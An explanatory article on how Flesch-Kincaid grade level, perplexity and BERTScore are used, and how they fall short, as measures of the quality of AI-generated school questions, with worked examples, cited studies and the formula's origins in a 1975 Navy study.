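# Flesch-Kincaid grade level, perplexity and BERTScore as measures of the quality of AI-generated educational text

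## What makes a generated question good, and why are automatic scores used to judge it?

Educational question generation is the automatic writing of questions for lessons, homework and tests. Most current systems use large language models, programs that write by predicting text one piece at a time, and they produce questions much faster than teachers can read them. Researchers therefore often assess the questions with three quick automatic scores. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level (FKGL) converts average sentence length and average syllables per word into a US school grade. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by matching their words using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for words with similar uses.

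Whether these numbers capture what a teacher cares about depends on what that is, and one arithmetic problem shows a good deal of it.

### What a teacher checks

*EDUMATH* (Christ, Molitz and colleagues, 2025) includes a fourth-grade problem in which a school orders 24 boxes of 15 books each for a book fair, and students must work out how many displays of 8 books it can make. The accompanying solution correctly multiplies 24 by 15 to get 360, then divides by 8 to get 45. But the problem fails because it was meant to exercise a state standard that covers only multiplication, and it also requires division. If a student gets it wrong, a teacher would have trouble telling whether the student can multiply two-digit numbers.

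Christ and colleagues ask teachers to judge four things, the last of which is alignment with the standard. An earlier one is solvability, which means that the problem must be possible to solve and have exactly one correct answer. In one rejected problem, Maria bakes batches of cookies with 2 1/6 cups of flour each, and students have to find how much more flour she needs for all of them, but the problem doesn't give the number of batches.

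Accuracy concerns the solution. *MATHWELL* (Christ, Kropko and Hartvigsen, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, judged accuracy by the final answer alone. In one of its problems, a dog shelter needs exactly 60 bags of food, but the model's solution adds a spare bag and reports 61. The later study also rejects a correct answer if a child could not follow the reasoning. One solution divides 378 pencils among 14 classrooms and correctly finds none left over, but then repeats the check so many times that it is unsuitable for a student.

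Educational appropriateness is the vaguest of the four. Teachers say whether they would be comfortable giving the problem to a student, based on its grammar, topic, realism and mathematical level. They rejected a problem that asked what fraction of a permission slip each student must turn in, and another in which each of Batman's punches knocks out seven people.

These faults mostly have little to do with the wording. The book-fair problem would meet the standard if it simply asked how many books the school had ordered, and its vocabulary, topic and sentence length would hardly change.

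*From Answers to Questions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different list of criteria for Chinese middle-school mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. It rates the fit to the requested knowledge point, the question format, the clarity of the wording (including whether there is a definite answer), the worked solution, and the use of a realistic situation. A purely abstract exercise rates "poor" on the last criterion, which some mathematics teachers might dispute. Every list, though, requires a question to be usable and to cover the right material.

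### What a test designer adds

A test designer also wants to know what happens when students sit the question. The usual tool is the two-parameter logistic model, which *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) uses to define two properties of a test question, or item. In its standard form, a student of ability θ answers correctly with probability

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here b is the difficulty, the ability at which a student has an even chance of answering correctly, and a is the discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker students. With a = 2, a student one unit below the difficulty succeeds about 12% of the time and a student one unit above it about 88%. With a = 0.5, the same two students succeed about 38% and 62% of the time, so the teacher learns much less from their answers.

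*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) points out that a hard question does not necessarily distinguish strong students from weak ones. Confusing wording, for example, can make a question hard for both.

Expert review is not enough to establish a question's difficulty or discrimination. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) cites studies in which students sometimes scored lower on model-written items that experts had reviewed favourably. By contrast, *From Model to Classroom* (2025) reports that generated reading questions for Portuguese elementary pupils matched human-written ones on both measures. How well generated questions work seems to vary with the subject and the generator, so checking them requires student responses, which researchers often don't collect. In *A review of automatic item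 generation techniques leveraging large language models*, Tan, Armoush and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 studies published up to August 2023 and found that many reported no measurement properties for their items.

A good question also requires the intended kind of thinking, which educators often describe with Bloom's taxonomy, a set of six levels from remembering a fact to creating something new. In *Automated Educational Question Generation at Different Bloom's Skill Levels* (Scaria, Chenna and Subramani, 2024), two experts graded 2,550 generated data-science questions on a nine-item rubric that starts with whether the question is understandable and ends with its Bloom level. The experts rated 78% of the questions as high quality. Both experts placed only about 66% of those high-quality questions at the level the prompt had requested. The rest either missed that level or left the experts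 divided about it.

### Fluency is a different matter

*QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) separates linguistic criteria (fluency, clarity, conciseness) from task-oriented ones, such as whether a student can answer the question from the passage. One of its passages mentions a Taoist text inscribed with the name of Töregene Khatun, the wife of Ögedei, and the intended answer is her name. One model wrote "Who was the name of Ögedei's wife?" Three raters gave this question 2.67 out of 3 for fluency and full marks on everything else, including answerability. Another model asked which Mongol ruler's name appeared on the text. That question got full marks for fluency, clarity and conciseness but only 1.33 for answerability, because it misdescribes the passage and would leave a student stuck.

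Fu and colleagues compared questions from 15 sources and found that fluency averaged 2.97 out of 3, while the match between question and intended answer averaged 2.59. Models were already writing nearly faultless sentences in 2024, so a fluency measure has little left to detect, at least in output of this kind.

Reading ease matters because a child who can't read a problem can't show what she knows about multiplication. But it is a poor measure of how hard the mathematics is. In one problem that teachers rejected in the MATHWELL study, Pikachu has a 60% chance of winning each round, and the student must find the probability that he wins all five. The sentences are short, but the probability of independent events is usually taught in high school or later.

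### What the scores stand for in papers

A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Christ and colleagues use FKGL as a proxy for suitability in the MATHWELL study, treating a grade above 8 as inappropriate for a generator that serves kindergarten through eighth grade. The EDUMATH study uses an average of eight readability formulas, including FKGL, for much the same purpose.

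Perplexity is a proxy for fluency. Scaria and colleagues note that such metrics typically examine only linguistic characteristics. Both word-problem papers make the much bolder inference that lower perplexity indicates a better problem. BERTScore serves as a proxy for similarity to human questions, and the same two papers also use it to measure how similar the problems within a collection are to each other.

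The same score can mean different things in different papers. *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design* (Jaldi, Saini and colleagues, 2026) uses FKGL and the related Flesch Reading Ease score as proxies for cognitive complexity, and BERTScore to check that questions on one topic stay consistent as the Bloom level rises. A high reading grade suggests a demanding question in that study but counts as a fault in the MATHWELL study.

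### The cost of asking teachers

Automatic scores are used mostly because they save the time and money that human ratings require. For the MATHWELL study, teachers spent 96.3 hours labelling just over 5,000 problems, at an average of 48 seconds per question. This amounts to about 7,200 readings, since many problems had two or three readers. For EDUMATH, Christ and colleagues recruited 1,372 people who identified as US teachers and paid them $12 an hour. At least two of them read each of 3,012 problems, and a third read those on which the first two disagreed. At a mean of about two minutes per problem, the first two readings alone took nearly 200 hours and cost about $2,350 in wages.

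A funded project may be able to afford human rating once, but it has to pay again for every new model, prompt or training run. Zhou and colleagues compared 46 models on 900 requests each, which produced 41,400 responses. At 48 seconds per response, reading them all once would take 552 hours. Formal testing costs even more. Tan and colleagues cite a 2010 estimate that developing one item for a high-stakes test can cost up to $2,000. Jaldi and colleagues call human annotation "costly and non-scalable", so a score that a laptop computes in seconds is tempting.

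### When a proxy deserves trust

BERTScore always needs a second text to compare with the generated question, such as a human-written reference question, while FKGL and perplexity do not. Fu and colleagues point out that one passage can give rise to many good questions, so a good question that differs from the reference gets a low score. A word problem written from scratch has no natural reference. Christ and colleagues compare their generated problems with a whole collection, the third- to fifth-grade part of the human-written set ASDIV.

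A score's usefulness also depends on whether it has to rank individual questions (the item level) or generators by their average quality (the system level). Suppose that 90% of generator A's problems meet all of a study's criteria and 60% of generator B's do, and that A's problems also have lower perplexity on average. Perplexity then ranks the two generators correctly. But if B's good and bad problems have the same distribution of perplexities, a teacher who keeps only B's lowest-perplexity problems will still find that 40% of them fail at least one criterion.

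Researchers often express how well a score sorts things as a rank correlation, a number from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Take five questions that teachers have ranked from best to worst, and two imaginary scores:

| Question | Teachers' rank | Rank by score X | Rank by score Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

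Spearman's version squares the difference d between the two ranks of each item, adds up the squares and, for n items without ties, computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For score X, the squares add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Score Y ranks questions A to D in the right order but puts the worst question at the top, so its squares add up to 20 and ρ is 0. In small samples, a high ρ can also occur by chance. A random order of five items has a 1 in 120 chance of being perfect, and comparisons of generators often include fewer than ten generators.

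Using Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves rather than their ranks, Fu and colleagues found an item-level correlation of 0.13 between BERTScore and answerability. Such correlations may be weak partly because most questions received top marks, especially on fluency and relevance. When nearly every question scores 3, there is little variation for any measure to track.

Teachers' judgments are an imperfect standard too. Two raters on the EDUMATH team, judging 100 problems, agreed 76% of the time on whether a problem met all four criteria, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.34. Kappa was this low because two raters who each passed about three quarters of the problems at random would agree about 64% of the time, and 76% is only a third of the way from 64% to full agreement. In the *QGEval* study, agreement on answerability, measured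 by a similar chance-corrected coefficient, rose from 0.35 to 0.66 after the raters discussed their disputed scores.

A proxy can't be expected to match human ratings perfectly, because human raters don't fully agree with each other. *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.77 between a language model's ratings of answers and those of human annotators. The correlation between the human annotators was 0.85, so it is fairer to compare the 0.77 with that than with 1.

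Validating a proxy means showing that it tracks the target property on the kind of text in question and at the level at which people will use it to make decisions. Jaldi and colleagues justify their choice of metrics by a "known correspondence to human judgments", but a correspondence found on other texts may not hold for three-sentence word problems. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, for example, comes from a 1975 study of Navy enlisted personnel. The level matters because a teacher choosing problems for a worksheet or a researcher filtering a training set decides item by item, while a school district choosing between two products needs only the average scores to rank them correctly. Evidence that a score ranks products correctly on average is therefore not enough to justify using it to choose individual problems.

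## How is a Flesch-Kincaid grade computed, and what happens when the text is one question?

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level needs three counts from a text: its words, its sentences and its syllables.

$$\text{FKGL} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

A text with 12 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a grade level of 4.68 + 17.70 − 15.59, or 6.8. Adding one word to every sentence raises the grade by 0.39, and adding one syllable to every tenth word raises it by 1.18.

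The formula descends from the Flesch Reading Ease score (FRE), which Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, published in 1948. It uses the same two averages, but higher means easier:

$$\text{FRE} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A Flesch Reading Ease (FRE) score of 60 to 70 is usually classed as plain English, and a score above 90 as very easy. FRE and FKGL mostly agree, but not always, because sentence length counts for nearly three times as much, relative to word length, in the FKGL formula as in the FRE formula. For example, a text with 9 words per sentence and 1.35 syllables per word is harder by FKGL than one with 6 words per sentence and 1.40 syllables per word (3.9 against 3.3), but easier by FRE (83.5 against 82.3).

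### The Navy study

The weights come from research prompted by training manuals that sailors couldn't follow. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) tested 531 enlisted personnel at four technical schools, most of them recent high school graduates with less than six months' service. Each took a standard reading comprehension test, which gave their reading level as a school grade, and then worked through nine of 18 passages from Navy manuals. The passages averaged 170 words and covered topics such as globe valves, fog and when to salute.

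The passages were turned into cloze tests, in which readers fill in every fifth word. Only the exact word counted, though minor misspellings were allowed. Kincaid and colleagues then graded each passage at the reading level where half the sailors filled at least 35% of the gaps correctly. Earlier research had equated 35 to 40% on a cloze test with about 75% on multiple-choice questions. Finally, the team used regression to find the weights on sentence length and syllables that best predicted the 18 grades.

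The fit was moderate. In their table, measured and predicted grades correlate at about 0.75 and differ by 2.1 grades on average. The weights were fitted to these same passages, so the formula would probably be less accurate on new texts. The report describes readability formulas as accurate to within one grade, which is hard to reconcile with its table. A passage on saluting had a measured grade of 5.8 and a predicted grade of 9.3. One on rope, full of short words such as "bolt ropes" and "yarns", had a measured grade of 16.1 and a predicted grade of 11.8.

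### What a grade means

A score of 8 strictly means that about half of the Navy recruits who read at an eighth-grade level would be expected to fill 35% of the gaps in a text like this one. It isn't a recommendation to use the text in eighth grade. Allan, McGhee and van Krieken (2005) point out in *Using Readability Formulae for Examination Questions*, a report for the English exams regulator, that students at the predicted grade would only just be able to understand the text. They also note that reading standards may have changed since researchers calibrated the formulas.

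A more serious difficulty for elementary school questions is that the easiest Navy passage had a measured grade of 5.5, so every score below that is an extrapolation. Kincaid and colleagues knew that the relationship between Flesch's older score and school grades had a slightly different slope at seventh grade and below, but they called this "of limited concern" because most Navy reading material was harder. Nearly all children's word problems fall in that range. The MATHWELL study by Christ and colleagues reports average grades for six collections of math problems, all below 5.5, ranging from 2.50 for its own teacher-approved set to 4.25 for a version of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school problems.

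*Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (Ehara, 2026) presents a theory that translates syllables into word frequency, using the fact that rarer words tend to be longer. With sentence length fixed, one Flesch-Kincaid grade corresponds to words that are roughly 15% rarer. Children's measured vocabulary growth per school year is nearly the same, so for the word term, one grade is about one year of vocabulary growth. The sentence term fits the theory less well, because the theory implies that the sentence weights in formulas of this kind should be four to eight times larger than they are.

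But longer words are rarer only on average. "Soccer" has two syllables and American second-graders know it, while "yarns" has one and may puzzle a child who reads it in a passage about rope. Such exceptions tend to cancel out in a long passage, but often not in a single question.

### Eighteen words

One of the problems that teachers rejected in the MATHWELL study begins "The soccer team has 32 players. Each player has 2 legs." It then asks "How many legs does the team have?" The stated reason for rejecting it was that this is a strange thing to ask about a soccer team. The problem has 18 words, 3 sentences and 24 syllables, if "32" counts as the three syllables of "thirty-two". Its grade is

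$$0.39 \times \frac{18}{3} + 11.8 \times \frac{24}{18} - 15.59 = 2.34 + 15.73 - 15.59 = 2.5$$

and its Reading Ease is 87.9, or "easy". Nothing in either number hints at the teachers' objection.

Small differences in wording or counting change the grade considerably. The shortened version in the table reads "The team has 32 players. Each has 2 legs. How many legs in all?"

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | FKGL |
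|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 3 | 24 | 2.5 |
| Original, "32" counted as one syllable | 18 | 3 | 22 | 1.2 |
| First two sentences joined by "and" | 19 | 2 | 25 | 3.6 |
| Shortened | 14 | 3 | 18 | 1.4 |
| Shortened, "32" counted as one syllable | 14 | 3 | 16 | −0.3 |

A child who can read the original probably doesn't need another year of school to read the version with "and". The longer sentence adds 1.4 grades, and the extra one-syllable word subtracts 0.2 by lowering the average number of syllables per word.

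The grade is unstable for short texts because the formula divides by small numbers. In a text of *n* words, each extra syllable adds 11.8/*n* grades, which is 0.66 of a grade in the soccer problem and 0.07 in a Navy passage of average length. Random variation in word choice also has a larger effect in short texts. Ehara puts the variance of syllables per word in ordinary English at 0.66. If a writer drew words independently from that distribution, the syllables-per-word term alone would give the grade a standard deviation of 2.3 across 18-word texts, compared with 0.7 across 170-word texts. Word problems use shorter words than most prose, so their standard deviation is probably lower, but it would still be large compared with the differences people want to measure.

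A Flesch-Kincaid grade can be negative because the formula subtracts a constant, 15.59, that was fitted to passages for adults, and it has no minimum of zero. With six words per sentence, the grade is negative when the average is below about 1.12 syllables per word, as with 20 syllables in 18 words. The lowest possible grade is −3.4, for a text in which every sentence is a single one-syllable word. Christ and colleagues interpret a negative score as a sign that the text is easy to read, which is reasonable, but it can't mean a reading level below kindergarten. Their set has a mean of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 1.76, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about one problem in thirteen has a negative grade.

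Allan and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 400 words, because most formulas expect samples of 100 words and a careful user would take several. Few questions are that long. Those in the MATHWELL set average 57 tokens, which are the words and word pieces that a language model reads. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) acknowledges that the traditional formulas were made for passages but treats them as "applicable to single sentences". The arithmetic works on any text with at least one word, but that doesn't make the resulting grade dependable. *CANVAS* (2026), a study of AI-written descriptions of art, calls Reading Ease coarse for texts of two or three sentences and uses it to compare models but not to assign grade levels.

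### The same formula in different software

The correct grade for the soccer problem is 2.5 under the Navy's rules. A user following the instructions at the back of the 1975 report counts syllables in numbers as people say them, so "1918" has four. The user also counts each grammatically independent unit as a sentence and usually treats a semicolon or colon as the end of one. The version joined by "and" might well still count as three sentences, which would give it a grade of 2.4 instead of 3.6.

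Software may not count the syllables in a number as a reader would say them. The MATHWELL study cites the Python package textstat for its reading levels. According to its documentation, textstat counts syllables with a hyphenation module, which looks for places to break a word at the end of a line. A number like "32" has none, so it would presumably count as one syllable, giving the soccer problem a grade of 1.2. Another package, sylcount, ignores anything that is probably not an English word when it counts syllables, according to its manual. If a program leaves out both numbers in the soccer problem, the grade is also 1.2.

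These choices affect the grades of real exam questions. Zahra and Burr (2018), in *Analysis of question text properties for equality monitoring*, scored 125 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam with Microsoft Word and with koRpus, a text-analysis package. Word's grades averaged 9.6 and koRpus's 8.2, and the two sets correlated at 0.66. That is low for two programs applying the same formula to the same text, and it means they often disagree about which of two questions is harder, although Zahra and Burr consider it high enough to call the programs comparable. The biggest gaps were in questions with many numbers and units, which is a concern for scoring math and science questions.

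Unusual layout can distort the grade even more. Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas*, ran ten health web pages through eight calculators. For a page on diabetes risk factors, the Flesch-Kincaid grade ranged from 9.9 to 20.4. After the researchers removed incomplete sentences and stray periods, it ranged from 11.0 to 12.2. This cleaning also removed more than a fifth of the text on half of the pages.

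The programs agree closely on clean prose. *Assessment of online patient education materials* compared Word with an online calculator on ten clean passages and found an average difference of 0.17 of a grade. The disagreements come mainly from text that isn't in plain sentences. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) traced differences in sentence counts among five Python libraries to partial sentences such as headings, and found that the libraries sometimes ranked the same texts differently. When the *CANVAS* researchers recomputed their 150 Reading Ease scores, 18 changed because of how the script split words at apostrophes, one by 6.7 points.

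Averaging over thousands of questions removes chance variation, but not errors caused by how the software counts syllables. Nearly every math problem contains numbers, so a program that undercounts their syllables lowers the average for the whole collection. The gap between the MATHWELL set (2.50) and ASDIV (3.56) is smaller than the shift from recounting one number in the soccer problem. The gap may well be real, because Christ and colleagues computed both averages in the same way. But comparing either average with a grade computed by different software in another paper would be of little use.

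### What the formula leaves out

Even a perfect count leaves out most of what makes a question hard or easy. Word order has no effect on the grade. If the words within each sentence of the soccer problem are scrambled, so that it starts "Team players the 32 has soccer", the grade is still 2.5. The order of ideas has no effect either, so a problem that asks its question before giving the facts gets the same grade as one that gives the facts first.

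The formula accounts for word familiarity only through word length. Ehara finds that letter counts and a list of familiar words both track word frequency better than syllables do. This problem is worse in school subjects, where the long words are often ones that students have just learned. Allan and colleagues cite "inertia" and "momentum" in physics, and "electroencephalogram" in a nursing exam. Replacing a one-syllable word with the eight-syllable "electroencephalogram" in an 18-word question raises the grade by 4.6, although most nursing candidates would know the word. Kincaid and colleagues similarly worried that repeated technical terms in the Navy's manuals were likely to inflate the score beyond the difficulty that a trained reader experienced.

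The formula also doesn't measure the background knowledge a problem requires. In another MATHWELL example, the Ninja Turtles order 8 pizzas of 8 slices and eat 2 slices each, and the student must find how many slices are left. Teachers marked it unsolvable because it doesn't give the number of turtles, which not every child knows. Adding the word "four" makes the problem solvable, but its grade is 5.2 with or without the word.

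A number affects the grade only through the syllables it has when read aloud. Changing the soccer team from 12 players to 77 raises the grade from 1.2 to 3.8, because "seventy-seven" has four more syllables than "twelve", even though the student has to double a number in both cases. Graphs, diagrams and notation have no obvious syllable count. Allan and colleagues cite a study by Shorrocks-Taylor and Hargreaves of national mathematics tests for 11-year-olds, in which the formulas' results differed significantly from experienced teachers' views of how hard the questions were to read. Allan and colleagues thought that experienced teachers could probably tell hard reading from hard mathematics, though these teachers may have mixed up the two.

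Multiple-choice options complicate the calculation because they usually aren't sentences. One of Allan and colleagues' example questions asks for "the name of the organ which pumps blood round the body" and offers lungs, heart, liver and kidneys. They recommend treating it as four sentences, each made of the stem plus one option, which gives a grade of 3.5. The grade is 5.4 if software runs the stem and options together as one sentence, and 0.4 if it counts each option as its own sentence, though students see the same text in every case.

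Survey designers face the same choice when several items share one stem. Stenger, Olson and Smyth (2023), in *Comparing readability measures and computer‐assisted question evaluation tools for self‐administered survey questions*, studied 150 survey questions and found that decisions about such formats strongly affected the scores.

### Formulas made for test items

A few researchers have tried to build a formula for single questions. The best-known result is the Homan-Hewitt formula, which Homan, Hewitt and Linder (1994) describe in *The Development and Validation of a Formula*. In the version that Allan and colleagues give, it is

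$$\text{grade} = 1.76 + 0.15\,W_{T} + 0.69\,W_{U} - 0.51\,W_{L}$$

Here *W*<sub>T</sub> is the average number of words per T-unit, which is a main clause and whatever depends on it. *W*<sub>U</sub> is the number of difficult words according to a published vocabulary list that gives each word a grade, and *W*<sub>L</sub> is the number of words with seven or more letters.

The soccer problem has six words per T-unit, one long word ("players") and presumably no difficult ones, so its grade is 1.76 + 0.90 − 0.51, or about 2.2. Joining the first two sentences with "and" barely changes the grade, because two main clauses are still two T-units. The pronunciation of "32" doesn't affect it either. In both respects the formula improves on Flesch-Kincaid for short texts.

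Oddly, though, the minus sign means that the formula rates a question as easier when its words are longer. This is probably a side effect of the regression, since difficult words are often long and the formula already raises the grade for them. Replacing "players" with the shorter "people" raises the grade by half a point to 2.7. Allan and colleagues fairly complain that minor changes to a question still shift the result too much.

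To test the formula, Homan and colleagues wrote sets of items at predicted levels from second to eighth grade and gave them to 782 students in grades 2 to 5. Average class scores differed significantly between the levels. This is better evidence than Flesch-Kincaid has for short questions, because it comes from children answering test items. But the analysis used class averages on sets of items, so it is weak evidence of how well the formula places any one question. It also measured whether students got the items right, which isn't quite the same as whether they could read them. Allan and colleagues suggest that harder concepts may come in harder wording, so the formula could predict difficulty even if reading isn't the cause.

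In *Readability Level of Standardized Test Items and Student Performance*, Hewitt and Homan (2004) applied the formula to a major standardized test and remarked that test developers rarely consider the readability of individual items. Allan and colleagues found much the same when they asked exam bodies in several countries. The major British boards screened their questions for readability but used no formulas. Only the Educational Testing Service in the United States reported using them, and it applied them to the passages that accompany questions, not to the questions themselves.

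## Does a lower reading grade mean that readers understand the text better?

Kincaid and colleagues fitted their formula to the results of a comprehension test. Later researchers have mostly asked people how easy a text is to read, or what level of schooling it suits, and checked whether the formula ranks the texts in the same order. Such ratings are quick to collect, but they record impressions, and a person can find a text easy and still misunderstand it.

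### Agreement with people's ratings

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) reviewed 18 papers on systems that summarise scientific papers for the general public, and found that more of them used FKGL than any other readability measure. They knew of nobody who had checked FKGL against readers of such summaries, so they did this with 60 summaries of 10 scientific papers, some written by experts and some by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Another team had already asked people to rate how easy each summary was to read, from 1 to 5.

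The Pearson correlation between these ratings and FKGL was only 0.16, with the sign set so that a positive number means agreement. Of the eight formulas, the two that correlated best with the ratings were Dale-Chall (0.37), which checks words against a list of familiar ones, and Coleman-Liau (0.36), which counts letters instead of syllables. Flesch Reading Ease reached 0.29 using the same two averages as FKGL, so the extra weight FKGL gives to sentence length probably lowered its correlation. With only 60 summaries, these figures are imprecise, and a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4.

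Cachola and colleagues also tried LLM judges, which are language models prompted to rate a text against stated criteria. They asked each model for a score from 1 (needs expert knowledge) to 5 (readable by the general public) and told it not to use Flesch-Kincaid or similar formulas. The five open models they tested had correlations between 0.45 and 0.56, with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the highest. All five had higher correlations than every formula, though the researchers picked the best of three prompts using the same 60 summaries, which inflates the judges' results a little.

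One of the summaries describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a four-word name with 11 syllables. Its FKGL is 13.9, or college level, but readers rated it 4.05 out of 5 for ease and the five models rated it 4 or 4.5. The writer explained the name as "a very serious lung disease". Those five words help a lay reader, but they also lengthen the sentence, which by itself raises that sentence's FKGL by nearly two grades.

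FKGL can also make a hard text look easy. A medical abstract about "GCDC" in patients' blood has a grade of 10.0, while an article for children about wind power has a grade of 16.5. Cachola and colleagues suggest that FKGL treats abbreviations as short words, even when they are obscure. Across ten collections of summaries, FKGL ranks computer-science abstracts written for specialists as the second easiest, behind only the collection written for children. Llama 3.3 ranks the same abstracts as the hardest. No readers rated these collections, but few people would consider the computer-science abstracts the second easiest.

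Cachola and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch. Most of the formulas estimate how many years of schooling a text requires, while the raters judged whether an ordinary adult could follow a summary. Even as measures of schooling, the formulas don't account for definitions or the background knowledge a reader needs. Cachola and colleagues recommend against using FKGL to evaluate plain-language summaries. But they don't extend this advice to judging whether school material suits an age group, which is what studies of generated questions use FKGL for.

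*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of text, including some school material. It uses Kendall's rank correlation, which is, apart from an adjustment for ties, the share of text pairs that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. In the table, a positive number again means agreement with the difficulty labels. The judge is Llama 3.3 70B, choosing between elementary, high school and graduate level.

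| Texts | Source of the difficulty labels | Average sentence length | FKGL | Count of difficult words | LLM judge, no examples | LLM judge, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | Three levels set by an expert writer | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Literary and informational excerpts (CLEAR) | About 111,000 comparisons of two texts by readers | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
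| GPT-4's answers to "why" questions | Three school levels chosen by people | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Human-written answers to "why" questions | Three school levels chosen by people | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Lectures and explanations from ScienceQA | Grade in the school curriculum | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

FKGL does worst on the summaries of scientific papers, where the harder summaries had, if anything, slightly shorter sentences. These summaries come from the same team as the ones Cachola and colleagues used, so the two poor results aren't independent. FKGL does better where harder texts also have longer sentences, and best on the human-written answers, which range from elementary to graduate level. The two studies therefore reached different results mainly because they used different texts.

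ScienceQA, a collection of multiple-choice science questions for grades 1 to 12, is the closest of the five sets to school use. FKGL's 0.40 there means it put about 70% of pairs from different grades in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting the difficult words works better. Belem and colleagues also found a simple count that matched or beat the popular formulas on three of the other four sets. On GPT-4's answers, the total number of words reached 0.46, because the answers people assigned to higher levels were longer.

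Part of the judges' lead over FKGL comes from how this coefficient works. When there are only three labels, FKGL can't reach 1 because it takes many different values. If the labels are equally common, its maximum is about 0.82, while a judge that picks from the same three labels can reach 1. On ScienceQA, which has 12 grades, the judge has the lower maximum, about 0.85 compared with about 0.96 for FKGL. The judge's lead of 0.60 to 0.40 there is therefore more convincing than the larger gap on the summaries. Another version of the judge, which scored texts out of 100, also beat FKGL on all five sets.

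None of this tests short questions. For ScienceQA, Belem and colleagues scored the lecture and explanation that accompany each question, which together average 183 words. The label is the grade at which the topic appears in the curriculum, so a judge can do well by recognising a high-school topic, whether or not a younger child could read the text. The version that scored texts out of 100 also tended to give lower scores to texts with numbers and names, which would be a drawback for word problems because they usually contain both.

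Some language models also rate readability poorly. Belem and colleagues tested an existing small model trained to rate readability, and its correlation was 0.00 on both sets of answers to "why" questions. They think the model put nearly all the texts in one class because the texts were all clear and grammatical. A companion model trained to rate how much expertise a text requires had correlations from 0.40 to 0.67.

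People's explanations fit this result. For 90 of GPT-4's answers, Belem and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for choosing a level. Wording was the most common reason, as in "Words like adherence are too advanced for elementary school". But people often justified the elementary level by examples and analogies (one said the examples were "what you'd say to a toddler"), and the high school and graduate levels by the topic and the prior knowledge it required.

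Asking a model directly worked less well in an earlier study, *Beyond Flesch-Kincaid* (Rooein, Röttger and colleagues, 2024), in which models sorted 4,548 ScienceQA texts into elementary, middle and high school levels. The study measured success by macro-F1, an average over the three levels that is 1 for perfect sorting and about 0.33 for guessing. Four small open models scored about 0.35 without examples, and GPT-4 scored 0.51.

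Rooein and colleagues then broke the task into 63 yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this text contain simple examples?", drawing partly on remarks by seven university students. A simple statistical classifier turned a model's answers into a level. Depending on the model, this scored between 0.45 and 0.77. The same kind of classifier scored 0.81 using 46 conventional measures, among them several readability formulas, and between 0.81 and 0.95 using both together. (The paper's text gives the best combined score as 0.86, but its table has 0.95.)

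In early 2024, counts and formulas still predicted school level better than the models' answers did, though adding the answers usually helped. By 2025, a newer model that Belem and colleagues asked directly did better than each single formula on texts from the same collection. The comparison isn't quite fair to the formulas, because Rooein and colleagues had trained their classifier on 3,638 labelled texts and combined dozens of measures in it. A formula can improve such a classifier even if the grade it gives a text is wrong.

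### Do simpler words and shorter sentences help?

Even a formula that matched people's ratings perfectly could mislead a writer. Hard texts tend to have long words and long sentences, but shortening them won't necessarily make a text easier to understand. This had become a practical question by the late 1970s, because the US armed forces were writing formula scores into the specifications for their manuals, and several states were doing the same in their rules for consumer documents.

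Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested for the Navy whether readers understand a text better when its reading grade is lower. They took eight passages from a standard reading test, most of them about 200 words long, and rewrote each in three ways. One version had simpler words, another had simpler sentences, and the third had both. The originals had an average reading grade of 11.3. Simpler words lowered it to 9.6, simpler sentences to 7.7, and both together to 5.5.

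Navy recruits read the passages in five experiments, which varied the reading time, the type of comprehension test, and whether readers still had the passage when they saw the questions. Duffy and U'Ren deliberately chose conditions that should have favoured the simpler versions. The recruits varied widely in reading skill, didn't know the topics and had little motivation to struggle with a hard text.

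A drop of nearly six grades made no practical difference to comprehension. The only practical improvement was among weaker readers, who did better with simpler words when they had to hand back the passage before seeing the questions. Yet simplifying the words lowered the grade least, by 1.7 grades. Simplifying the sentences lowered it by 3.6 grades and didn't help anyone to a useful degree.

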